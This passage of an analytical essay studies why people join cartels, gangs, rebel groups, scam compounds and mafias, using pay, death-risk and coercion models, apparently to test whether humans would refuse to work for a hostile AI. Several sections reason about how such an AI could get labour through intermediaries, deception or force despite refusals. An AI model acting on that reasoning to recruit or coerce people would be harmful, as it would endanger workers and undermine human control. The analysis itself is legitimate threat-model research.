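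That figure depends on several assumptions:

- The lookout runs the same risk as the average member. Gunmen probably die more often, as soldiers and managers did in Rio, so a lookout's risk is lower and his price higher.
- The model's death rate is right. If the cartels had only 100,000 members and lost the same 6,500, the risk would be 6.5% and the price about $35,000.
- He would run no risk of a violent death outside the cartel. This is false in towns where cartels fight, so joining adds less than 3.7% and the price should again be higher.
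- He gets $140 every week for hours comparable to those of a legal job. At $113 a week, the premium falls to about $900 and the price to about $25,000.
- He cares only about money and death. Prieto-Curiel notes that the cartel also provides food, transport, uniforms and a sense of belonging, which would raise the price.

Counting prison lowers the price of the lookout's life. In the model, 5,700 members went to prison in 2021, about 3.3% of the total, and Prieto-Curiel estimates an average sentence of eight years. Each year of membership therefore leads to an average of about a quarter of a year in prison. If the lookout counts only the legal income he would lose there, prison costs him $1,300 a year. That leaves a premium of about $1,000, and the price of his life drops to about $27,000. If he would give up $9,000 to avoid a year in prison, the whole premium is gone, and he should refuse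 the job even if he put no value on his life. Some members keep working for their cartel from inside prison, so they lose less than this calculation assumes.

The dollar figures for the three groups date from 1995, 2004 and 2026, so the implied prices are easier to compare as multiples of full-time legal pay. The Chicago premium is for 20 hours of work a week and includes the chance of promotion.

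| Group | Wage premium per year | Chance of death per year | Implied price of a life | Price in years of legal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago gang, before the conquest | $1,300 | 5% | $26,000 | 3 |
| Chicago gang, after the conquest | $4,700 | 9% | $55,000 | 7 |
| Rio gangs | $670 | 10% | $6,500 | 2 |
| Jalisco lookouts | $2,300 | 3.7% | $60,000 | 12 |

### Why people accept these terms

Recruits most likely take these jobs because they are poor and young, care little about their future, and want the status as well as the money. They are not well paid for the danger, though many of them still earn more than they did before. Ignorance of the risk probably plays a part, but it would have to be extreme to explain their decisions by itself. For a Jalisco lookout to take the job while valuing his life at $1 million, he would have to believe that his yearly risk of death was 0.23%, one-sixteenth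 of the estimated risk.

Gang members in Rio had little reason to be that wrong. More than half had been in armed fights with rival gangs, and about two-thirds had been in gunfights with the police. About 39% had voluntarily quit the drug trade at some point, and all of them had returned by the time they were interviewed. People who return to a job know roughly what it pays and what it involves. They may still be too optimistic about their own chances. A 16-year-old can know that one in ten members dies each year and still expect to survive, and Levitt and Venkatesh accept that such optimism would make their estimates of V too low.

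Recruits may be more mistaken about pay. Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that estimates based on cartel job advertisements on social media range from $11,000 to $18,000 a year, compared with the ledger rate of about $7,200. The advertisements may be for better jobs, or they may be false, as cartel offers often are. At $11,000, the premium would be about $6,000 and the implied price of a life about $160,000. A recruit who believed the advertisement would be making a less reckless choice than one who expected the ledger rate.

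Status and protection clearly have some value, because people in Chicago paid for them. Besides its foot soldiers, the gang had 60 to 200 "rank and file" members, who were unpaid and paid dues of about $50 a month. In return they got protection, status and, if they dealt drugs on their own, a reliable supply. About one in 200 of them died by homicide each year. When a foot soldier died, the gang spent up to $5,000 on his funeral and family, about three years of his pay at the early rates.

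But benefits of this kind cannot explain everything either. If a Jalisco lookout valued his life at $1 million, a 3.7% annual risk of death would cost him $37,000 a year, and belonging to the cartel would have to be worth seven times what he could earn legally each year. If he valued his life at $200,000, the risk would cost him about $7,400 a year, and belonging would have to be worth about $5,000 a year, which is believable for a teenager with few other sources of respect.

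Gang members in Rio said they joined mainly to make a lot of money and to support their families. About half said they would quit if they could earn a lot doing something else, and 30% said they would quit for a legitimate job. Carvalho and Soares still find the decision to join hard to explain by money alone, and suggest that poor self-control and a strong preference for immediate rewards may play a role. That fits the ages of their sample, since 58% had started between 13 and 15. But recruits do care about danger, as the Chicago foot soldiers showed by wanting more pay in wartime.

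The Rio data also offer weak evidence about conscience, the motive on which the refusal argument depends. Gang members were 19 percentage points less likely to be religious than other young men in the favelas. With other characteristics held equal, young men with no religion were 4 to 13 points more likely to join. Religion may keep young men out of gangs through moral scruples, or by providing company and supervision they would otherwise get from a gang, and the survey cannot separate the two.

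Scruples and fear kept most young men out, but the share who joined varied by place. Prieto-Curiel estimates that about 1% of Mexican men born in 1990 ever join a cartel. Perhaps 6.5% of young men in Rio's favelas worked for a gang. In the Chicago neighborhood, about a quarter of males aged 16 to 22 were foot soldiers, in a gang that paid less than the minimum wage for most of the period. Nobody asked the other three-quarters how much pay they would have wanted.

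## How job losses and better jobs change the supply of recruits

Gang members in Rio de Janeiro had less schooling than their neighbors and came from poorer homes, which suggests that poor legal job prospects push young men into crime. But a violent home could make a boy both leave school and join a gang, in which case a better job offer might not keep him out. To separate these explanations, economists look for events that made legal work better or worse for reasons unrelated to crime, then compare the people or places most affected with those barely affected. Such studies from Mexico, Peru and Liberia find that people move toward illegal work when it pays better relative to legal work. Only the Liberian study covered people's interest in joining an armed group.

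### When legal work disappears

China's exports to the United States grew quickly in the 2000s, and Mexican factories that sold the same goods lost business. Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2019), in *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico*, used this to study how lost factory jobs affect drug violence. They predicted each municipality's job losses from the industries it had at the start and the growth of China's total exports. A town that specialized in goods China also made was likely to lose jobs whatever its cartels were doing. Comparing towns by their actual job losses would have been misleading, because violence can itself drive factories away.

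The main sample covers 520 urban municipalities from 2007 to 2010. A fall in factory employment of one standard deviation, or roughly five jobs for every 100 workers outside farming, raised the yearly rate of drug-related homicide by 5.4 per 100,000 people, compared with an average rise of 15 over those years. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.2, so the true effect could be close to zero. The effect is much clearer for 1998 to 2003, when Chinese competition hit a largely different set of towns, and for 1998 to 2013. Towns that lost more factory jobs from 2007 to 2010 generally had not seen larger rises in homicides over the previous 15 years, which they would have if they had always been on a worse path.

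The effect of job losses on homicide depended on who lost work and where. It was about 12 homicides per 100,000 people when the lost jobs were the kind held by men under 30 with little schooling, and about 5 for other jobs, though both estimates are noisy. Job losses had no effect in towns where no drug group operated at the start, but the effect was about 30 per 100,000 where a major trafficking organization was present.

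Homicide counts don't measure recruitment, however. Dell and colleagues suggest that factory closures lead to killings by making lookouts, the largest group of cartel employees, cheaper to hire. Lookouts have to know the area, so a cartel can't easily bring them in from elsewhere. When local lookouts become cheaper, moving cocaine through the town becomes more profitable, and cartels fight over the town. Cocaine seizures rose in the same towns, which fits this account. But cartels fighting over a more valuable town could kill many people without hiring many more workers.

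Violence can also rise for reasons unrelated to workers. In *NAFTA and Drug-Related Violence in Mexico*, Hornung, Hidalgo and Selaya compared municipalities on and off the likely smuggling routes to the US border before and after the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994. Homicides on the routes rose by 27% of their earlier average, and changes in workers' outside options do not explain the rise. The researchers think open borders made smuggling more profitable, so cartels fought over the routes.

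Evidence from Mexican farms comes closer to measuring illegal work itself. Between 1990 and 2005 the price of maize in Mexico fell 59%, partly because the trade agreement opened the market to American maize. In *From Maize to Haze*, Dube, García-Ponce and Thom (2016) asked whether farmers who lost income turned to drug crops. They compared about 2,300 rural municipalities according to how well the local climate suited maize. Since a boom in drug farming could affect the price of maize, they used only price changes that came from American weather and the exports of China, Argentina and France.

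Nobody records how much marijuana or opium poppy Mexican farmers plant, so Dube and colleagues used the area of drug crops that the army destroyed. Because of the fall in maize prices, the army destroyed 12% more marijuana and 4.7% more poppy in a municipality very well suited to maize than in one poorly suited to it. The marijuana effect was 14.5% where farmers had a narrower range of other legal crops and 10.9% where they had a wider one. These effects probably reflect more planting rather than harder searching by the army, because they were larger far from military bases and police headquarters, where drug fields are hardest to find.

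The same price fall also raised the chance that a cartel operated in a well-suited municipality by about 10 percentage points more than in a poorly suited one, while the average chance over the whole period was under 6%. Dube and colleagues think the cartels fought more because poorer farmers accept less for their drug crops, which makes controlling their land more profitable, and not because the cartels had more gunmen.

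They also suggest why hardship might weaken conscience. Some households avoid drug crops on moral grounds even when those crops pay better. As a household gets poorer, each extra peso matters more to it, and it may set its scruples aside even though drug crops pay no more than before. If that is right, the share of people who would refuse a hostile employer shrinks when times are hard. But the data show only that drug farming grew, and growing poppies is very different from killing for a cartel. There is also some contrary evidence. When researchers asked Colombian farmers how much coca they would plant under various conditions, the answers depended little on what legal work paid.

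### When illegal work pays children more

Worse legal jobs and better illegal ones should affect the participation condition in the same way, since both raise the wage premium. In 1999 Colombia, with American support, began a campaign against drugs that included spraying coca fields from the air. Coca became scarcer, its price doubled between 1997 and 2002, and farmers in Peru planted more of it. Sviatschi (2022), in *Making a Narco*, studied what happened to children in Peru's coca-growing districts.

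The doubling of the coca price led parents in coca districts to put more of their children to work, raising the share of children aged 11 to 14 who worked by 12 percentage points, or about 30%. In areas with a lot of coca, the school dropout rate around the start of secondary school rose by 26%.

Sviatschi used records of everyone in Peruvian prisons in 2015 and 2016 to see how these children turned out. People born in coca districts who were 11 to 14 when coca prices were high were about 30% more likely to be in prison as young adults. High prices before or after those ages made no clear difference. Convictions for violent and drug crimes rose, but convictions for theft and other property crimes did not. Higher prices for legal crops also led children to work, but those children were no more likely to end up in prison. The same was true of children from districts that grew coca mainly for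 traditional uses such as chewing. Sviatschi concludes that the young adults in prison had learned the cocaine business as children, made contacts in it, and stayed.

The prison records don't show whether anyone worked for a trafficking group. About 4.6 in every 1,000 people in the study were in prison, so the 30% increase from the coca boom amounts to one or two more prisoners per 1,000. This leaves out people who worked in the cocaine trade without being caught, but it suggests that most of the exposed children did not become serious criminals.

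### When legal work pays better

The most direct test of how better jobs affect recruitment is a randomized experiment in Liberia. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) studied a program that offered farm training, counseling, tools, and supplies to former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The men who received the offer were chosen at random, so later differences between them and the other men should be due to the program.

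Fourteen months after the program ended, the men who had accepted farmed more, earned more from farming and spent roughly a fifth less time on illicit work. They were also less interested in fighting for pay in a war in neighboring Côte d'Ivoire. This last result is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring recruitment by a violent employer, though it relies on the men's own reports.

Because of a problem in the program, some men did not receive their supplies and expected a cash payment later instead. These men cut back on illicit and mercenary work the most. A future payment gives a man a reason to stay, whereas he could sell tools he had already received and go to war. Training without capital seems to have had little effect.

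Peru's government also paid mothers about $30 a month, which added roughly 20% to family income, if their children attended school at least 85% of the time. The program reached districts at different times, so Sviatschi could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. The payments reduced the effect of high coca prices on work by children aged 11 to 14 by about a quarter, and the area planted with coca fell by 34%. They may also have kept some of these children out of prison later, but only 3% of the people in the prison analysis had experienced both high coca prices and the payments at the relevant ages.

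No comparable experiment has measured what Mexico's social programs do to cartel recruitment. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimated it in 2025 with a version of their cartel-size model, which adds money for social programs and for security. Mexico spends $8.84 billion a year on programs for about 10.7 million vulnerable people, who receive $832 each on average. If v is the yearly payment and σ measures how strongly people respond to it, recruitment is proportional to

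e^(−σv)

so each extra dollar cuts recruitment by the same percentage. According to the paper, recruitment would be 26% higher without the payments, which implies that σ is about 0.00028 and that every extra $100 a year reduces recruitment by almost 3%. The last row of the table extends the formula to the point where recruitment halves, the scenario in the 2023 paper.

| Yearly payment per person | Recruitment compared with today |
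|---|---|
| None | 26% higher |
| $832 (today) | the same |
| $1,040 | 6% lower |
| $2,600 | 40% lower |
| About $3,300 | 50% lower |

Raising the yearly payment from $832 to $3,300 would give a young man about $2,500 more a year, slightly more than the whole estimated wage premium of a Jalisco lookout. In the model, that stops only half of the recruits from joining, and it would cost about four times the present budget. The current payments stop about 5,000 people a year from joining, or one for every $1.8 million spent, although they also help millions of people who would never have joined.

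The effect on violence is smaller still. With today's spending, killings between the two largest cartels would rise by 15% within a decade. The best split of the same money between security and social programs would lower the total cost of these cartels over 30 years by less than 1%. Even the paper's most ambitious plan, which combines payments of $2,600 with at least seven times the present security budget, would take about 14 years to shrink the cartels. A 40% drop in recruitment on its own would leave about 11,600 recruits a year, close to the 12,200 members that cartels lost to killings and prison in 2021.

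These projections depend on how strongly the model assumes people respond to money. Cartels could also raise pay to keep recruiting. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues accept this but argue that higher wages would make each member less profitable, so the cartels would still choose to be smaller. I doubt the cost would restrain them much, since by Caulkins and colleagues' figures, a 1% rise in American drug prices would more than cover it.

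It is harder to tell from Mexico's experience whether social programs reduce recruitment. Andrés Manuel López Obrador's government spent nearly $7 billion on programs for young people under the slogan "Grantees yes, hitmen no". Arrests of young people in cases linked to organized crime nearly tripled, according to Latin Post's *Despite Billions in Social Programs, Youth Arrests in Mexico Linked to Organized Crime Nearly Triple* (2026). In the first five months of 2025, state prosecutors reported 1,862 such arrests a month in drug cases. But arrests depend on policing as well as on crime, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the programs. Much of the money also went to the wrong people. Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that the richest 30% of Mexicans receive a third of all social spending.

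### Why most poor people never join

Most people from places with few jobs never work for a cartel, although Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who led the Sinaloa cartel, explained his career by saying that where he came from "there are no job opportunities". Mexican cartels recruit about 19,000 people a year. Even if all of them came from the 10.7 million people who receive the social programs, only one recipient in 560 would join each year. If poverty were the main cause, the share should be far higher.

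The objection shows that poverty is a poor predictor of who will join, but pay can still affect how many people do, because a change in pay only has to sway the few who are close to joining. In the Peru prison study, fewer than 1% of people were in prison, yet higher coca prices raised the number in prison by about 30%.

Location explains part of the difference. Factory job losses in Mexico had no effect on homicide in towns without drug groups, probably because unemployed men there had no drug group to join. Some people who never join a cartel have therefore never had the chance, so their staying out is little evidence that they would refuse.

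Family and age also matter. Prieto-Curiel cites a study of Mexican prisoners in which common triggers for crime included domestic violence, often combined with heavy drinking, and having relatives in prison. Prieto-Curiel also cites research on more than 10,000 members of Italian mafias, many of whom joined early in life. Two Mexican civil society organizations estimate that 145,000 to 250,000 young people are at risk of recruitment, according to Mexico News Daily's *Up to quarter-million youths at risk of being recruited by organized crime*. They list poverty, family violence, leaving school and living near criminal groups as risk factors.

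If recruits start young, job programs for adults come too late for many of them. Mexico's main youth employment program, which began in 2019, offers on-the-job training to people aged 18 to 29 who neither work nor study. Its designers assumed that idle young men were the most vulnerable to recruitment, which the Oxford Department of International Development questions on its website. In Peru the damaging ages were 11 to 14, and most gang members in the Rio survey had joined when only slightly older.

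Some recruits of any age would also stay even if better jobs were available. Only about half of the Rio gang members said that high pay elsewhere would make them quit, and some of those might have stayed anyway.

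## Recruits who are deceived or forced

A better legal job can keep a young man out of a cartel only if he knows the other offer comes from a cartel and is free to turn it down. Some recruits in Mexico answered an advertisement for ordinary work and learned on arrival that they had joined a cartel, while others were forced to join. These cases are relevant to the fourth premise of the refusal argument, that deception and force would not bring in enough workers to replace the people who refuse.

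### Fake job offers in Mexico

El Colegio de México, a Mexico City university that has studied criminal recruitment on TikTok, describes a pattern in several disappearances in and around the capital. Young people found a job on social media, took a bus to the state of Jalisco to start work, and soon disappeared.

Mexican police arrested a man known as "El Lastra", whom the security ministry accused of recruiting for the Jalisco New Generation cartel. In March 2025 the security minister, Omar García Harfuch, said that El Lastra's group moved recruits to a training site, took their phones, cut them off from the outside world, indoctrinated them and sent them to different states (Latin Times, 2025). El Lastra also said that the cartel killed people who resisted the training or tried to escape. The ministry based its account on his testimony (La Jornada, 2025), so parts of it may be wrong.

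In this pattern, recruits have to believe the lie only until they arrive. After that, guards keep them from leaving. The hired van driver in Krook's imagined bank robbery, by contrast, might never learn the truth.

The advertisements may be more accurate about the pay than about the work. El Cronista's *El trabajo de la muerte*, an undated article on recruitment by one of Mexico's most powerful criminal groups, reports a promised wage of at least 4,500 pesos a week (about $220), when the minimum wage was 1,672 pesos. The promised wage is close to the $225 that gunmen earned according to the Jalisco ledgers. But someone willing to guard a warehouse for $220 a week may refuse to work as a gunman for the same pay.

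President Claudia Sheinbaum said in October 2026 that the government had identified 1,800 social media pages, most of them on TikTok, that criminal groups appeared to be using to recruit young people. About 800 were already offline and the government was trying to get the other 1,000 removed, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Gobierno detecta mil 800 páginas de reclutamiento de jóvenes*. The number of pages doesn't show how many people were recruited, since one page may have attracted dozens of people and another nobody.

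The best-known meeting point is Guadalajara's main bus station, in the suburb of Tlaquepaque. The local government says that in two years its police stopped 94 people there who might otherwise have disappeared, 51 of them minors. A police commander, Martín Escobar, told the journalist Marcela Turati that fake job offers on social media had attracted many of them, but that some had not been deceived (Aristegui Noticias' *Redes sociales, telaraña perfecta para enganchar a jóvenes con falsas promesas* (2026)). The 94 come to about one a week, compared with 370 recruits a week nationwide in the cartel-size model. They are also unlikely to be typical, since police can spot a confused teenager more easily than one who knows where he is going.

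Virginia Ponce of Manos Buscadoras, a group that searches for missing people, says recruiters now look for children aged 13 to 16 (El Financiero, *Crimen organizado diversifica sus tácticas*, 2026). In November 2026 the authorities found two missing youths, aged 16 and 18, in military-style uniforms in Sinaloa. El Financiero's *Localizan a dos jóvenes de 16 y 18 años presuntamente reclutados* (2026) describes them as presumed recruits.

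The authorities in Jalisco say that recruiters also work through relatives, friends and acquaintances. Toribio (2026), in *Crimen organizado recluta a menores entre amigos, familiares y falsas ofertas*, reports that the approach can begin with promises of money, protection and belonging. A boy whose cousin makes such a promise may know that the cousin works for a cartel but not that he won't be able to leave once he joins. Recruits like him are partly willing and partly deceived, so any estimate of the share who join freely depends on how one classifies them.

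### The ranch at Teuchitlán

The best-documented training site is the Izaguirre ranch in Teuchitlán, Jalisco. In September 2024 the National Guard handed ten people detained there to state prosecutors and sealed the property. In March 2025 Guerreros Buscadores de Jalisco, a collective that searches for missing people, entered the ranch and found more than 400 pairs of shoes, along with clothes and personal belongings. It also reported many charred bones and described the ranch as an extermination camp.

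Federal prosecutors accept part of this. In April 2025 Alejandro Gertz Manero, then attorney general, called it "absolutely proven" that the cartel had used the ranch for recruitment and training since 2021, according to La Voz's *Fiscalía de México descarta presencia de crematorios en rancho del cartel*. El Quintana Roo reported that the proof consisted of confessions, witness statements and documents. Gertz added that Jalisco's human rights commission had warned local authorities about the site in 2021 and that they had done nothing.

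Prosecutors reject the claim that the cartel burned bodies at Rancho Izaguirre. Investigators found fragments of human remains, some with signs of burning, but laboratory tests on soil and building materials showed no sign of cremation on the property (Mexico News Daily, *No cremations occurred at Teuchitlán mass grave, says AG*, 2025). In October 2026, with 92% of the forensic work done, prosecutors were still denying mass incineration (Jiménez, *Rancho Izaguirre*, 2026). The collective disputes the prosecutors' conclusion and says that the state's forensic institute holds strong evidence against it (Análisis Urbano, 2025).

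The state's handling of the ranch makes the dispute hard to settle. Mexico's National Human Rights Commission, the CNDH (2026), found that state investigators had failed to secure the site and that thieves had taken three of its seven vehicles. The forensic institute received biological samples in September 2024 but did not compare them with the DNA of missing people's families until March 2025. That month officials let in so many visitors that they lost control of the scene. The institute published a list of 1,842 items from the ranch without a proper chain of custody.

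Other accusations are still unresolved in court. Prosecutors accused Teuchitlán's mayor of organized crime and involvement in disappearances (MVS Noticias, *FGR confirma prisión preventiva para el alcalde de Teuchitlán*, 2025). Twelve officials are under investigation over the evidence, and by July 2026 their first hearing had been postponed four times (Notisistema, *Posponen audiencia por caso Rancho Izaguirre*).

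Nobody disputes that the cartel ran a training camp for about three years after someone reported it to the authorities. This matters more for recruitment than the disputed parts, because a group that can do that faces few consequences for using force.

### When force is cheaper than pay

Beber and Blattman (2013), in *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, ask why some rebel groups abduct children when they could pay adults. In their model, a leader gives a recruit a task and sees only whether it succeeds. An adult recruit chooses an effort a between 0 and 1. The task succeeds with probability a, and the effort costs him a². He gets u_G if it succeeds and u_B if it fails, and either can be a reward (a positive number) or a punishment (a negative one). His expected payoff is

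a·u_G + (1 − a)·u_B − a²

and his best choice is a = (u_G − u_B)/2. His effort therefore depends only on the gap between the two outcomes. A reward of 1 for success and nothing for failure makes him work exactly as hard as nothing for success and a punishment of 1 for failure. In both cases a is one half.

A reward of size x costs the leader x², and a punishment of the same size costs him κx², where κ is at most 1. In the example, he either pays the reward half the time, at an average cost of 0.5, or inflicts the punishment half the time, at an average cost of 0.5κ. At κ = 0.05, one of the values Beber and Blattman use, punishment costs him one-twentieth as much as reward. They expect κ to be low where a group has no popular support to lose, where its foreign backers don't care about abuses, and where the army fails to protect civilians.

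The drawback of force is that the recruit wants to leave. His expected payoff is 0.25 with the reward and −0.75 with the punishment. By the participation condition, he stays under threat only if he expects life outside the group to be worse than −0.75. The leader must find people whose prospects are that bad, or make escape dangerous enough, or seem dangerous enough, that staying looks better. Guards, confiscated phones and distant camps serve that purpose. The leader pays for these instead of part of the wage, and *The Industrial Organization of Rebellion* (Beber and Blattman 2010), an earlier version of the paper, lists cheap supervision among the conditions for forced recruitment.

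The model also explains why the victims are young. A child is usually a worse fighter than an adult, so if nothing else differed, the leader would always take the adult. The leader would prefer a child only if children are easier to indoctrinate or expect to gain less by escaping.

Beber and Blattman tested this on the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 people in northern Uganda. The rebels took almost anyone they found in the homes they raided, so differences between younger and older captives should reflect age and not who wanted to join. The survey covered 1,360 young people, about half of them former captives. Fourteen-year-olds were about twice as likely to be abducted as nine- or 23-year-olds. Captives taken at 11 to 13 stayed a year on average, while those taken at 24 to 26 stayed four and a half months. The rebels trusted the older captives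 with a gun much sooner. A bodyguard of the group's leader, Joseph Kony, recalled him saying he used young soldiers because "the adults always escaped."

Only 5% of the captives received a material reward. The group relied on violence and on convincing captives that they could not go home. It made 12% of them kill a relative or close friend, so that they would expect their community to reject them. When the government offered an amnesty, Kony banned radios and told anyone who had heard the news that it was a trick. Ugandan organizations then broadcast messages of welcome. One rebel commander said that by 2004 the broadcasts had led to orders to stop abducting people, because new captives would tell the others the truth and cause mass desertion.

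Even before that, the group lost most of the people it took. About 82% eventually escaped and survived, and captivity lasted about nine months on average. Tens of thousands of abductions produced a force of a few thousand fairly dedicated fighters, although many captives only carried loot for a few days.

A comparison of about 40 African rebel groups gives some support to the idea that groups use more force when punishing people has few drawbacks for them. Groups backed by a foreign government were roughly 40 percentage points more likely to force children to join, perhaps because they didn't need the goodwill of local people. The sample is small, and researchers had to judge from scattered reports how each group recruited.

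Blattman (2010) argues in *The economics of child soldiering*, a blog post about the research, that able people have good outside options, know it, and run away if someone coerces them. Forcing people to do skilled work has a second problem, which the model leaves out. A leader can easily see whether a porter has delivered his load, but an engineer working under threat can do a job badly in ways that a guard won't notice for months. Forced labor should therefore work best where the task is simple or the result is easy to measure.

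### Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

At least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in online scam operations, mostly in Southeast Asia, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *A Wicked Problem* (2026). In 2023 the same office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people were being forced to run scams in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia (UN Geneva's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*). The newer figure covers more countries and includes people who may have come willingly, so comparing it with the 2023 estimates doesn't show how fast the industry grew.

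Many operations occupy walled compounds with armed guards, and some compounds are as large as small towns. Workers there pose as romantic partners or officials, promote fake gambling and cryptocurrency sites, and extort money online. Managers also have captives recruit others, appear in recruitment videos, open bank accounts for stolen money, and beat fellow workers. Survivors described working 16 or more hours a day, having their passports confiscated, and being tortured for missing targets.

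This work is harder than carrying loads or standing guard, and some of the captives are well educated. Of the 19 survivors OHCHR surveyed, 11 had a graduate degree. Force can work here because managers can check every day how much money each worker brings in. One Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. The operators also paid most survivors some wages, but no survivor got everything they had been promised.

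Most workers were deceived about the job, the conditions or both. Some knew the work was fraud, but most of them did not expect to be locked in. One man from Myanmar was unemployed and in hiding after joining the resistance to the military government. He took the job after learning it was scamming because he saw no other option. Recruiters relied heavily on trust. Of the 19 survivors, 14 had heard of the job from someone they trusted, and some of those people had also been fooled.

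The survey also bears on the second premise of the refusal argument, that workers would learn of the employer's hostility. Fifteen of the 19 had never heard of the compounds. A Vietnamese survivor had heard rumors but thought the compounds existed only abroad, and the job on offer was in Vietnam. A Chinese survivor signed official warnings about trafficking without reading them. Public knowledge of a dangerous employer does not protect people who don't connect it with the job they are offered. If a hostile AI hired through intermediaries, many of its workers could be unaware that they worked for it, even if everyone knew it was hostile.

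Raids have not stopped the compounds from finding new workers. Some 7,000 people left compounds on the Thai-Myanmar border in a little over two weeks in February 2025, but observers told OHCHR that operations often restart or move after a raid and quickly replace the workers they lose. Criminals also reportedly use AI models to search social media for people with money or job problems who might fall for an offer.

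### A shortage of willing workers, or a cheaper source of labor

If enough people accepted honest offers, criminal groups would seem to have little reason to lie to recruits or lock them up. Fake advertisements and guarded camps therefore seem to be signs that too few people will work for the wage offered, which supports the third premise, that nearly everyone would refuse. The Lord's Resistance Army fits this reading best, because it was unpopular from the start, paid almost nothing, and would have had few fighters without abduction.

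Criminal groups may instead deceive and force recruits because this costs less than hiring willing workers. Scam operations fit this explanation better. OHCHR cites an estimate that the industry in the Mekong region earns more than $43.8 billion a year. Divided among 300,000 workers, that is about $146,000 each. A Bangladeshi survivor's 18-month contract demanded $200,000 in profit, or about $133,000 a year. Operators with that much income could probably have hired many willing scammers at good wages. Much of the money may go on bribes and laundering, but little of it reaches the captives. El Lastra's claim that the cartel killed recruits who resisted, if true, also suggests that replacements were easy to find.

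A lie in an advertisement also does not prove that the truth would have failed to attract workers. An honest advertisement would attract the police as well as applicants. Recruiters also have their own reasons to lie. Survivors of the compounds reported bonuses of $300 to $2,000 for each new worker, so a recruiter gains from deceiving people even when volunteers are available.

On either reading, deceit and force did supply the workers, so both count against the fourth premise. How much they count depends on how many workers an AI would need. Cotra's guess starts at around 30 million, and the scam industry's 300,000 people are about 1% of that. If thousands were enough, 300,000 would be many times more than the AI needed.

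Better data could show which reading is closer to the truth, since the two predict different things:

| Evidence | If willing workers are scarce | If deceit and force are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of willing members while forced recruitment grows | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| People who apply knowing who the employer is | Fewer than the group has places for | More than it has places for |
| When forced recruitment grows | After heavy losses, or when legal jobs improve | When police and courts weaken |
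| Replies to advertisements that name the cartel | Far fewer than to fake ones | Nearly as many |

Pay records would be the most useful, but the Jalisco ledgers cover too little time to show a trend. A survey of how members joined could at least measure how many were willing, tricked or forced. In Mexico the answer would matter most if the forced or tricked share were near 37%, because above that share willing recruits alone would have been too few. Prisons would be the easiest place to ask, although prisoners have an obvious reason to say that the cartel forced them.

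## How mafias choose members and keep them

Italy's mafias admit few people, choose them slowly and expect them to stay for life, because a full member knows who the other members are and often who ordered which murder. They could not keep losing people as the Lord's Resistance Army did, which lost about four in five of those it abducted and went on abducting more. A group can tolerate such losses when its captives carry loads and know little.

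### Why a mafia turns people away

In the 1960s, Italian prosecutors struggled to convict mafia members without testimony from insiders. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino et al., 2013) describes the early trials. One judge charged 114 people over a war between Sicilian clans, and the court convicted ten. In 1969, another 64 defendants, all from the town of Corleone, went on trial over a feud that had killed more than fifty people, and the court acquitted all of them. No mafia member had testified, and few outsiders would risk being killed for testifying.

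In the 1980s two members of Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia, gave evidence against the organization. Tommaso Buscetta and Salvatore Contorno supplied most of the crucial evidence for the Maxi Trial in Palermo, which ended in December 1987 with 360 convictions among 474 defendants. Nineteen bosses and killers received life sentences, and the others received prison terms totaling 2,665 years. Buscetta also described the Commission, a council of leading members, which allowed prosecutors to hold the bosses responsible for crimes that others had carried out.

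Each new member is therefore a risk to all the others, and the risk adds up quickly. Suppose everyone who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. If ten people know it, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. If 100 people know it, the chance is 37%, and if 200 do, 13%. A mafia that doubled its full membership might not last, whereas a cartel can hire a hundred more lookouts because a lookout has little to reveal.

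A mafia can thus be short of people it trusts even when plenty of others want to join. The refusal argument instead predicts a shortage of willing people. But Karnofsky's AIs would face the mafia's problem of finding people they can trust, since any one of their human allies could go to the police.

### From candidate to member

Most of what outsiders know about admission to Cosa Nostra comes from members who later testified. The sociologist Diego Gambetta drew on their accounts in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), which treats the mafia as a business that sells protection where people cannot rely on the state. Admission usually goes through four steps:

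1. Observation. Members watch a young man for years, often without telling him why. If he grew up in the neighborhood, they already know whether he talks too much and whether he has relatives in the police.
2. Proof through crime. He runs errands, collects extortion money and in many cases kills someone on a member's orders. This tests his nerve and excludes undercover police officers. It also gives the members evidence they could use against him.
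3. Sponsorship. A member vouches for him, and other members can object. The sponsor will share the blame if the recruit turns out badly.
4. Initiation. A senior member explains the rules and pricks the recruit's finger so that blood drips onto a picture of a saint. The picture burns in the recruit's hands while he swears that his own flesh should burn if he betrays the others.

The criminologist Letizia Paoli, in *Mafia Brotherhoods* (2003), treats this ceremony as a contract of brotherhood. Unlike an employee, who agrees to do specified work for a set wage, the new mafioso agrees to become a different kind of person, with duties that nobody lists in advance. The participation condition is hard to apply here, because he cannot weigh the harm of orders he hasn't yet heard.

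There is less research on who gets in than on how they get in. *Recruitment into organised criminal groups*, a review of 47 studies of many kinds of group, found that the most important factors were ties to family, friends and workmates, a criminal background, and criminal skills. *Organized crime groups*, a later review by Calderoni, Comunale and colleagues (2022), found relatively strong evidence that men and people with a history of crime and violence are more likely to join, but only weak evidence that social ties with members or a troubled family make joining more likely. The evidence is generally weak, according to the review, partly because researchers define organized crime groups so differently.

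The stronger finding is that most recruits have already broken the law, often violently, before a group takes them in, as one would expect if recruits prove themselves by committing crimes. These men had already overcome whatever scruples keep other people out, possibly for reasons unrelated to the mafia.

### Relatives and outsiders

The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy, avoids much of this work because its clans recruit mainly blood relatives. Marriages between clans extend the pool. A member's son grows up under observation, and if he testifies, he may send his father, brothers and cousins to prison.

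Cosa Nostra also takes in members' sons, but relies less on kinship. *Beyond the Godfather*, an interview about research on mafia recruitment, mentions an old rule, probably Cosa Nostra's, against admitting more than two members of the same blood family. The rule may have stopped groups of brothers from taking over a clan or putting their relatives' interests first. Recruits then came from the members' neighborhood and background but were not necessarily related to them.

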